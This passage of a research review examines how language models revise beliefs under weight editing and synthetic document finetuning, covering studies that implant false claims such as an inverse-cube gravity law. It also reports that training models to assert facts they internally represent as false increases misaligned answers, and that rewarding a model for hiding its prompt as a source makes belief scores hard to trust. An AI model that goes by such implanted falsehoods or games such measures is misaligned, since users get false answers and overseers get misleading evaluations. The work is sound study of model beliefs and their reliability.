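Li and colleagues take the 95.6% as evidence that any edit to an isolated fact will clash with the rest of a model's knowledge, but this model's weights had not been edited. It still had all its original information about Paris, so we would want it to correct a false opening. The fall to 6.6% is more interesting because the story turns a revision into an update. The model can keep treating the tower's long history in Paris as true and add one later event. This requires giving up far fewer beliefs, which is also what AGM recommends. However, the model may only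 have been following the story in its prompt.

Their own editing method, CODE, trains a model to reason without the story as it did with it. After CODE, the models contradicted the new fact in 4.4% to 11.9% of cases in the main tests, compared with up to 57.6% for other methods. They also answered up to 75.3% of questions that combined two facts. This approach suits facts that can change, but for Darrieux's mother tongue, the story would have to explain why everyone had been wrong about it.

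### Whether models have learned to revise beliefs

Suppose a model has beliefs, and some setting of its weights would add the new belief and adjust all the others correctly. Hase and colleagues ask why a few training steps that make "English" more likely after one prompt should find that setting. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and training on human feedback uses a fixed set of ratings. Neither requires the model to take in new information and work out what else must change. If models never learned to revise their beliefs, more training of the same kind can't use that ability.

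Hase and colleagues also cite evidence against this conclusion. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. They gave famous people aliases made of random letters. The first stage contained "definitions" that linked an alias to a name and, in separate documents, questions and answers that used only the alias. Each definition began with one of two tags, random strings that stood for a reliable and an unreliable source. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

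The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. Afterwards, the model answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The second stage did not reward this difference, because it included no questions and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was greater in larger models. Puzzlingly, when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

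Weighing a source by its record is part of what Bayes' rule requires, so this is evidence that ordinary training can teach something like it. But the experiment tested only part of belief revision. The aliases were new to the model, so it had no old belief to give up, and the experiment measured how much the model learned from each statement, not which other beliefs changed as a result. The mechanism may also be simple. As a partial explanation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that, after the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag changed the weights in a direction more similar to training on the matching answers.

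#### Revising beliefs within a prompt

Models do much better when the evidence is in the prompt. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight types of protein and six possible experiments, and gave models all the probabilities needed to identify a protein from the results. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, three open models came close to the exact Bayesian answer in the simpler worlds, and Gemma-4-31B performed as well as the ideal agent.

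Developers can also train this ability. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights after seeing a traveler's earlier choices. A version of Gemma-2 9B trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version trained on the travelers' actual choices. Probes also recovered the assistant's credences about the traveler more accurately from the first model's middle layers than from the second's.

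In both studies, the model draws a conclusion from evidence it can read, and its weights stay the same. A weight edit gives the model no evidence to reason about. CODE is an attempt to connect reasoning with weight editing by training the weights to reproduce conclusions that the model reached by reading a story.

Editing may even make a model worse at handling evidence. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that a long series of weight edits disrupts how a model weighs an outside document against its own memory, including for facts that nobody edited. The usual locality score doesn't detect this effect.

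### Two ways to express a credence

Even if a developer knows the right credence, a model can express it in two ways. To express 80% confidence, it can give the word "French" a probability of 0.8, or write "French, I'm 80% sure" with a probability of 1. If the developer wants 95%, increasing the probability of "French" to 0.95 may leave the model still writing that it is 80% sure. Training it to always write "French, I'm 95% sure" makes the probability of "French" 1, so the model looks overconfident to anyone who reads only that probability.

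Hase and colleagues say nobody knows whether a model's token probabilities or its written statements express its real credence. Training on human feedback encourages models to express doubt in words, or not at all, and on some benchmarks it makes token probabilities a worse guide to accuracy. Hofweber and colleagues define credence using the probabilities of yes and no, and deliberately leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure", which lets researchers check whether a model's statements about its confidence match its credence. In the decision experiments by Smolin and Wilder, the strongest models' stated probabilities predicted their choices very well, so an edit that changes only token probabilities may fail to change the stated ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured internal states and written statements separately, and found that both drifted away from Bayesian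 updating as an interaction got longer.

A model's credences can also vary between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers usually broke the laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the same questions in one chat, the share fell to one in ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. So a model may have no single set of credences for an edit to revise, unless each conversation is its own agent, as Goldstein suggests.

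### A world with known right answers

To avoid some of these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate what a rational agent should believe after each edit. They started with facts from Wikidata and added dependencies between pairs of relations. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. From these they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences covering 100,000 facts.

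The corpus is deliberately noisy. It has ten plain sentences about each fact. At least six of them give the main answer, and the rest may give other answers. The corpus also includes sentences labeled as true or false, some of which use "and", "or" or "not". Hase and colleagues trained a transformer with 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus, and it memorized over 90% of the facts.

Their rational agent is a statistical model that counts sentences. If the corpus has $N$ sentences about where person $s$ studied, $n_u$ of them name school $u$, and there are $K$ possible schools, its credence in that school is

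$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{1 + n_u}{K + N}$$

To get the credence in an occupation $d$, it averages over the schools:

$$P(d \mid s) = \sum_u P(d \mid u)\,P(u \mid s)$$

An edit counts as just enough extra sentences to raise the credence in the new fact to at least 0.95. This deals with part of the missing-context problem, because every edit comes with a definite amount of evidence.

#### An example with invented numbers

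Suppose a man attended either a law school or a school of architecture, and is either a lawyer or an architect. Nine sentences name the law school and one names the school of architecture. The credence that he studied architecture is $(1+1)/(2+10)$, or about 0.17. If 70% of the architecture school's graduates and 10% of the law school's become architects, the credence that he is an architect is $0.17 \times 0.7 + 0.83 \times 0.1$, or 0.20.

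Now suppose the model is edited to state that he attended the school of architecture. To raise the credence in this to 0.95, the edit must carry the weight of 188 extra sentences, because $(2+188)/(12+188) = 0.95$. The credence that he is an architect then rises to $0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.67$. A rational agent that thought he was probably a lawyer should now think he is probably an architect.

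The edit should matter much less if his occupation is already on record. Say a professional register lists him as a lawyer, and such registers are right 99% of the time. The entry is 99 times as likely if he is a lawyer as if he is an architect, so it divides the odds on "architect" by 99:

| Evidence about his occupation | Credence in "architect" before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Only his school | 20% | 67% |
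| His school and the register | 0.3% | 2% |

Both kinds of evidence point the way we would expect, but the register is much stronger evidence, so he is almost certainly a lawyer who happened to study architecture.

### What the edits changed

Hase and colleagues edited the model with a method similar to ROME. Each edit used 40 training steps to make a rank-one update to MLP matrices. They then compared the model's answers and probabilities with the rational agent's. They counted an answer as correct if it was the one the agent found most probable at that point.

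| Measure | All edits: before | After | Edits that should change a linked fact: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact correct | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Linked fact about the same subject correct | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation for another subject correct | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Average error in the linked fact's probability | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Average gap between a fact's probability and that of "true" for the same statement | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

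The model learned each new fact and its answers about other subjects hardly changed, so the edits would score well on the usual tests of success and locality. But when a new school should have changed someone's most likely occupation, the model gave the new occupation only 1% of the time. For example, one edit changed Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University. In this artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model didn't make that change.

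This result is less damning than it looks, because it depends on a feature of the artificial world. Of the facts about a person, the rational agent's formula for occupation uses only their school. That is correct for this corpus, because the program that wrote it drew an occupation afresh each time from those typical of the school. But the language model had read ten sentences about the person's own occupation. In the real world, such sentences are like the register in the example, and someone who has read them should mostly keep the old answer. A fairer test would edit the schools of people whose occupations the corpus never mentions, so that the school is the only evidence.

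The last row of the table doesn't depend on that feature. If a model gives "San Salvador University" a probability of 0.95 as the place where Coates studied, it should give "true" about the same probability when judging the statement that Coates studied there. The average gap between the two was 0.40 before any edit and 0.52 afterwards. The model had memorized sentences labeled true or false without connecting them to the same sentences without labels. The probabilities of a statement and its negation were also inconsistent before editing, and the average error hardly changed afterwards (from 0.22 to 0.23). An edit to one sentence can't change related sentences if the model never connected them, so much of the problem is due to the model rather than the editing method.

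Edits that corrected the model's mistakes had the same weakness. When edits supplied facts that the model had failed to learn in training, it always answered correctly, but the gap between the fact and the true-or-false judgment grew from 0.33 to 0.54.

#### How far the result applies to large models

The model in this test has about one-eighteenth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, which is itself small by current standards. Hase and colleagues say that it lacks some basic logical abilities and that edits to a larger model might do better. It also learned only to predict text, so on Hofweber and colleagues' account it had no beliefs to revise. Its formal language has no paraphrases and no distinct speakers, so the test cannot show whether an edit changes what one simulated speaker says but not what another says.

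The rational agent was also given the dependencies between relations in advance, along with a full count of the relevant sentences in the corpus. Neither is available for a model trained on trillions of words from the internet, so nobody can calculate the exact credence it ought to have after an edit. Ripple-effect benchmarks show that edits to larger models also miss many consequences, but these benchmarks mostly test consequences that are certain. Little testing has been done on whether a large model's credence in someone's occupation rises from 20% to 67% after an edit, or only to 30%.

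### What an edit amounts to

Suppose a developer edits a large language model to say that someone studied architecture. The model gives the new answer under most wordings but still treats the person as a lawyer, even though the only evidence for that was the school it named before the edit. Whether the edit failed depends on what kind of thing the developer edited.

**If the model has integrated beliefs**, the edit was a failed attempt at belief revision, because the credence in "lawyer" should have fallen with the credence in the law school. A successful edit would produce the same beliefs as a rational response to evidence, even though the model never saw evidence. This is compatible with AGM, which sets conditions on which beliefs may follow from which but doesn't require the thinker to have reached them by reasoning.

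If the patchwork view is right, the edit was a local repair. The developer replaced the associations that produced the old school but not the one that produces "lawyer", which would need a separate repair. Neither AGM nor Bayes' rule specifies how a collection of separate associations should change, so the useful standard is how many of the wordings and tasks that matter to users now get the right answer.

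An edit to an agent simulator changes what one simulated speaker believes, or perhaps what several believe. If every speaker gave the new answer, the model would be worse at predicting what misinformed people write. The standards of rational revision still apply, but to each speaker separately, so the edit failed only if a speaker who now names the new school still treats the person as a lawyer.

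In a database, this edit is record-keeping, and it succeeds as soon as the new entry is in place. Correcting the outdated occupation is up to the people who maintain the records, and the source and date of each entry would help them more than a credence would.

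## Training on documents that assume a new fact

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) gives a new claim the background and supporting reasons that a weight edit lacks. A developer might generate biographies, film reviews and interviews from a world in which English-speaking parents raised Darrieux in Bordeaux, then train the model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. The documents specify details that a weight edit leaves open, such as where she was born, and mention her English in many situations. SDF looks more promising than adjusting one matrix if the aim is to change a belief rather than an answer.

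### How SDF works

Slocum and colleagues start from what they call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world where the false claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and some consequences. For the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for example, it can explain whether a year on Earth is still the same length. The procedure then has four steps:

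1. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and then suggests specific documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, criticizes them and revises them.
3. The researchers put a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the model to predict the text of both kinds, but not the tag.

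The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens each and total about 20 million tokens per claim, which cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Belief in a claim usually began to appear after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most documents.

The tag and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up the claim where it isn't relevant. Without them, a model trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval might mention the drug when a user asked for advice about a career in healthcare policy. A person who believed that account wouldn't bring it up there. The two precautions reduced this problem a lot but didn't remove it.

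Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims fall into four classes according to how strongly they conflict with what the model learned before:

| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the model's training text ends earlier |
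| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that presented the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For weight editing, they turned the universe context into a list of single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit, which protects a sample of the model's other stored facts.

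The comparison measures belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. The researchers judge it by whether the model uses the fact, whether the fact holds up when challenged, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

### From the oven to the maintenance budget

Some tests of whether a model uses a new claim are harder than others. For the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than 350°F, the easiest question is what temperature to use. A harder task is to write code for a smart oven, where the model has to supply a default temperature that the prompt doesn't mention. Then there are questions about the claim's direct consequences, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its hot equipment.

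The hardest questions require rough estimates. One example is estimating what a bakery spends each year on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long its ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. Suppose a bakery has ten ovens that cost $7,000 each. If ovens last ten years at 350°F, replacing them costs $7,000 a year. If running them at 450°F cuts their life to seven years, the cost rises to $10,000 a year. The question mentions neither temperature, so nothing in it would lead a model that has only learned to write "450" after "cakes should be baked at" to give the higher figure.

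Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, skipping responses that fitted both. Both prompting and SDF usually led the model to use the false claim in its tasks and estimates, though less reliably for the egregious claims. After training on the inverse-cube law, the model adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly on all of these tests, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest. Using more rewordings of each edit didn't help consistently.

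In the AlphaEdit comparison, splitting the story into separate facts causes problems of its own. An edit that says "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't specify which amendment, while a sentence with enough context to be clear gives the algorithm a messier key. The comparison therefore shows that a list of small edits is a bad way to implant a complicated claim. It is weaker evidence about whether AlphaEdit could match SDF on a single fact, such as Darrieux's mother tongue.

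The SDF models gave answers in line with the false claims about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, even though all the synthetic documents were in English.

### Challenging the claim

A model might use a false claim because the prompt or the training encouraged it to, and drop the claim when someone objects. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim in a four-turn conversation.

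Prompted models often gave up the claims under these challenges. The SDF models mostly kept them, except for some of the egregious ones. These models sometimes gave Claude arguments for the claims, using supporting details from the documents.

More reasoning hardly affected whether a model accepted the implanted claims. The researchers used SDF to implant six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and asked it to look for contradictions with other things it knew. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made no consistent difference, and the model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it recalled that 350°F was common advice for cakes, compared that with the implanted 450°F, and still chose 450°F. Larger models were no better than small ones at resisting the false claims, and on some tests they accepted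 them more readily.

#### The inverse-cube law

Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force between them to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, the force would fall to an eighth. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues gave the model a text asserting that law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could say that the law was false.

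This is hard to reconcile with a single state that governs everything the model does about gravity. The patchwork view explains it easily. On that view, the documents tied the inverse-cube law to physics problems, while a request to find errors still triggered what the model had learned from real textbooks. A defender of fragmented beliefs could reply that solving problems is a large category, so the false law is more than a response to one wording. But if a physics student used an inverse-cube law in every exercise, then marked it wrong in someone else's work, you would be unsure what the student believed.

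The request may explain some of the contradiction, because the model is told that the text contains an error and an inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate. A useful control would be to give the unedited model the same request with a text that uses the correct law. If it sometimes called the inverse-square law false, this test would partly measure how readily a model calls a statement false when told to expect an error.

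### What the truth probes detected

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' activations. They trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge, then checked whether its classifications had reversed for each implanted claim, with the new claim now classified as true and the old fact as false. Both SDF and prompting produced this reversal for most claims other than the egregious ones.

The prompting result makes the SDF result less impressive, because prompted models often abandoned the same claims as soon as someone challenged them. A reversal on this probe therefore can't be enough to show a lasting belief. The probe may partly respond to what is assumed in the conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with long conversations also suggest.

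In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single direction in the activations could still pick out the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on statements about 59 of these 60 topics, labeled by whether they were actually true, then tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. Since some of the implanted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing that a claim came from synthetic documents.

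This probe distinguished most of the false claims from genuine knowledge. It failed only on highly plausible ones, namely every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it.

The claims about events after the cutoff are weak evidence about belief revision, because the model had no earlier belief to revise. Their false versions were also often easier to believe than the truth, because the researchers had picked surprising news. For example, one false version was that the Assad government in Syria had not fallen. The unedited model already tended to agree with these false versions. The three claims from before the cutoff are more relevant, since the model had seen reports that contradicted them. The results on those claims are encouraging for SDF, but they cover only three claims in an 8-billion-parameter model.

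Detection also does not prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. A model could fully accept a claim and still represent it as unexpected, just as people can believe facts that surprise them.

### Repeating a fact and varying it

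To find out why SDF works, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Training on these paraphrases worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for questions about consequences and tasks that used the claim indirectly.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied the same difference with much less text. They taught small Qwen3 models invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C." One kind of training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and a consequence of the fact in a practical situation.

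A lenient grader and a strict grader scored the model's answers to new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The lenient grader accepts "Zorvathine melts below −10°C", which states the relevant fact without answering the question. The strict grader accepts only the conclusion that the container would melt. If lenient accuracy is much higher than strict accuracy, the model can often state the fact without using it. The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

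The varied examples included consequences of the fact, so the model might have learned something close to the test answers. To check this, the researchers trained it on 24 varied prompts that only involved recalling or rewording the fact. The gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Repeating the same statement more often did not consistently improve results on the harder questions. Variety evidently helped even without examples of consequences, although the training prompts may still have resembled the test questions in other ways.

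#### What happens when the model learns something else

A model that believes a fact should still believe it after learning an unrelated one. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. By the strict standard, the model answered 46% of the questions correctly when it was trained on varied examples, compared with 1% when it was trained on repeated statements.

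The surprising part is which training mattered. In a second experiment, they taught one fact and then ten others, and varied the two stages separately:

| Training on the first fact | Accuracy after ten repeated-statement facts | Accuracy after ten varied-example facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model could still use the first fact later depended almost entirely on how it learned the next ten facts. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Training on one repeated sentence seems to disrupt the model's use of other facts, perhaps because it pushes the model towards a few stock responses.

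The weights still held some trace of the earlier facts, though, even when the model could no longer use it to answer questions. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, the sentence stating that fact was still more likely than before training. Typically, 69% of the original increase in its log-probability remained. Similarly, after a weight edit, "French" can remain in the weights while the model answers "English".

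In their main tests, Slocum and colleagues implant one claim at a time in a model and challenge it in conversation. A model that keeps the claim through an argument with Claude may still lose it in the developer's next round of training.

### When models recall a fact but don't use it

Other researchers have had more trouble getting SDF models to act on what they learned. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, mainly with two open models from OpenAI. The models answered direct questions about the implanted facts well, but in later tasks they often neither mentioned the facts nor acted on them.

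The remedies they found make it harder to say that SDF installs one general belief. A model trained on documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming may not connect this to a task of rewriting software in TypeScript. Documents saying that European rules require particular error checks "when refactoring TypeScript services" worked better. Putting the test prompts in front of the training documents worked best, though it made some models much worse as chat assistants. They also left out the tag, and in some experiments the ordinary web pages, both of which Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models mentioning the claim too often.

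Højmark and Scheurer suspect that smaller models have this problem more, which would help explain why Llama 3.3 70B did better. The tasks may also matter, since writing oven code more or less requires choosing a baking temperature, while little in a programming job suggests that European regulation is relevant. People also fail to think of things they believe, so a model that doesn't use a fact may still believe it. But if the fact affects only tasks that resemble its training documents, the patchwork view describes the result well.

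*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar limit. Training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitude they expressed in answers to directly related questions, but not in answers to loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect a practical task. These results are weaker evidence about factual beliefs, because someone can learn a good deal about factory farming without changing how they carry out a given task, whereas an oven temperature has much clearer consequences.

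### Effects on neighboring beliefs

If an implanted claim belongs to a connected set of beliefs, accepting it should make some other claims more likely and others less likely. For instance, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 would make it more likely, but not certain, that schools updated their science lessons in 2025.

One researcher tested such consequences in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using a truth probe to estimate the probability of each claim before and after SDF. For each implanted claim there were 20 related claims that should have become more likely, along with their negations. The table gives the average changes:

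| Implanted claim | Model | Implanted claim itself | Related claims | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False advice on baking cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| The answers to sums depend on where you are | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Only training on the claim about sums clearly moved related claims in the right direction in both models. Training on the cake advice did so in the smaller model but left related claims almost unchanged in the larger one. The dwarf planet claim is a poor test because the probe gave it a probability of 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one before training. Training also changed the smaller model's verdicts on unrelated claims, so some of the apparent success in that model may come from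 a general disturbance.

Other evidence points to a general disturbance. Before training, the probe gave obviously true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than obviously false ones in the 8-billion-parameter model. After SDF the difference was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations didn't reduce it, but training on mathematical reasoning brought it down to 0.75, so false content can't be the only cause of the drop. In a related result, Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF models were much worse than the original at judging whether various people, places and things were real or fictional.

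SDF might therefore succeed partly by making the model worse at telling fact from fiction, so that it accepts more claims in general. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the implanted claim with other false claims that were equally implausible before training and never appeared in the documents.

### Documents that admit to being false

A rational reader gives less weight to a document labeled as false. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something untrue. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the other claims. Yet when the researchers showed a model one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified it as untrustworthy.

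Other signs of reliability also had little effect. It made no real difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Training the model first on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing SDF did not help it resist either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a source's record had a small effect, but their training had first made the source useful for predicting the right answers.

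So SDF can produce something that behaves much like a belief without the model weighing the documents as evidence. The result can still be described as belief revision, since AGM doesn't require any particular route to a belief. But it's hard to say that the documents persuaded the model, because a person who changed their mind after reading 40,000 documents, each marked as false, would be showing poor judgment.

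One instruction did prevent training from implanting the false claims. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt said that the facts were false and that the assistant had to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false claims. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. That would fit the view of a language model as a simulator of many speakers, because the effect of the same false statements depended on which speaker the model learned to attribute them to.

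### Asserting a fact while still representing the truth

Training can also make a model state a new fact as its own while its activations still favor the old one. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3.6-27B in *Knowingly Wrong*. They chose 12 news events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome, invented a false outcome for each, and created two sets of training answers.

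For one set of questions and answers, they instructed a model to answer as if the false outcome were true and never to acknowledge that it was false. For the other, they described a coherent world in which the false outcome had happened, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew the outcome was true. They then removed these instructions and trained only on the questions and answers. Both versions taught the model to assert the false outcome, so both would have passed a test of recall.

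A truth probe showed how far the old fact had survived. The measure is

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the probe's average scores for statements of the true and the false outcome, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated prompts. If the true statements average 2.0, the false ones 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, then $m$ is 1.5, and the probe still ranks the truth well above the falsehood. A negative value means that the false outcome has overtaken it.

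Many models still had a positive margin after training on the instructed answers, but most had a negative one after training on answers from the coherent story. The story displaced the old fact more thoroughly, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a model contradicts a false claim less often when a story explains it.

#### The link with misalignment

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also asked the trained models questions unrelated to the false outcomes and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. Among the models trained on instructed answers, those that still favored the truth most strongly gave the most misaligned answers. The correlation between the margin in favor of the truth and the share of misaligned answers was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Training on a claim about Pluto produced more misalignment than the margin predicted, and the 0.96 figure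 seems to exclude that claim. Training on the coherent story led to less misalignment than training on instructed answers for 11 of the 12 facts.

They attribute this to an inconsistency inside the model. Training a model to assert what it represents as false, they argue, teaches it something like dishonesty, which then spreads to other subjects. Their experiments with mathematics fit this explanation. As the wrong solutions used in training became more absurd, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. The trained models wrote wrong solutions, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the right answer a higher probability.

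The probe's margin predicted behavior on unrelated questions, which is the important result for the question of belief. Labels about news events contain no information about whether a model will give harmful advice, so something the probe picks up is connected with the model's wider behavior. This counts against the common criticism that probes only return the researchers' own labels.

It is less certain that this something is a surviving belief. The most implausible outcomes might require larger changes to the weights, and those changes could cause misalignment by another route while also leaving the old fact more intact. The wording could also matter, since a classifier that only counted words could tell the instructed answers from the story-based ones. At the same margin, models trained on the story-based answers were less misaligned, so the margin isn't the whole explanation. The study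 covers 12 facts, and its models were trained only on questions and answers, so it doesn't show how SDF documents would affect misalignment, though their detailed settings resemble the coherent stories more than the bare instructions.

A chatbot trained to say that Darrieux's mother tongue was English could therefore give that answer every time and still represent "French" as true, and the usual scores for an edit would not detect this.

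### One model for any false fact

SDF needs a new set of documents and a new training run for each group of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on examples with a false claim in the tag, followed by a document that assumed the claim was true. The model learned to predict the document but not the tag. Other examples used true claims, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood, and some left the tag empty or filled it with something irrelevant.

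They then tested Qwen3-8B on claims that hadn't appeared in training. A response counted towards the belief rate only if it followed the claim and never mentioned the tag or prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Some of that rise probably comes from the model no longer mentioning the source. In a separate test, the original model followed the claim in 30% of its responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. After training on 40 claims with 500 documents each, those figures were 57% and 32%. The trained model followed the claims more often, which is clearly about belief, but it also cited the prompt less often when it did, which may not be.

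Compared with models given SDF on the particular claim, these models abandoned the belief more often when a question assumed the true fact or when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. Ordinary SDF also easily implants claims about events after the model's training, but here the model tended to attribute such claims to the prompt, presumably because it could not have learned them anywhere else.

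#### Training against the measure

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. Another model read each response, including the reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 if the response followed the claim without naming its source, and 0 otherwise. This raised the belief rate further, to about the level of SDF on some tests.

Sutradhar and Roger warn that the extra training makes the belief rate harder to trust. Before it, a phrase such as "the provided facts state" was useful evidence that the model was following an instruction. A model can earn the reward either by coming to treat the claim as its own knowledge or by still following the instruction without saying so, and its score is the same either way. They used different questions for the main tests, but a model that has learned not to mention the instruction could easily leave it out there too.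 Anyone who improves an editing method by training on a test of belief faces the same problem, because the model then learns how to answer partly from the test itself.

They therefore looked for signs of doubt inside the model with a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that activations in the middle layers are pushing the model towards. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The count was high when the original model processed a false claim, but in the model trained with the tag it was about as low as for true claims.

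The count was already low before the reinforcement learning, so the reward for staying silent can't explain it. But the document training might have taught the model not to check whether claims are true. Every document agreed with the claim in its tag, so doubting the claim would never have helped the model predict the text. A model that had stopped checking would also produce no thoughts of the word "false", without necessarily believing the claim.

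### Belief-like behavior and many associations

All these results could still show only that the models behave as a believer would. Slocum and colleagues compared the SDF models with a Llama model told to pretend that a claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct and multiple-choice questions, but poorly when it was also told to examine its own reasoning. The SDF models did better on that second test, so they weren't just doing what the pretending model did.

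But the comparison doesn't cover every kind of pretence. When a prompt tells a model to pretend, another instruction in the prompt to say what it really thinks can cancel the first. After SDF, the prompt contains no instruction to pretend. If 20 million tokens had taught the model to play a character who bakes at 450°F, the model might stay in character and defend that temperature in every argument. Sturgeon and colleagues found that thorough training in a character's views made a model defend them far more often, while the readings from its truth probe changed only slightly.

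How serious this is depends on what a belief is. On a dispositional account, a model has a belief if it acts on the claim in every relevant task, in several languages and under pressure. If it is playing a character but never slips out of it, it isn't pretending in any sense that matters. The gravity model would still fail this test, because its disposition changed with the task. A representationalist would want to find the internal state that produces both the oven code and the maintenance estimate, and check that altering it changes both.

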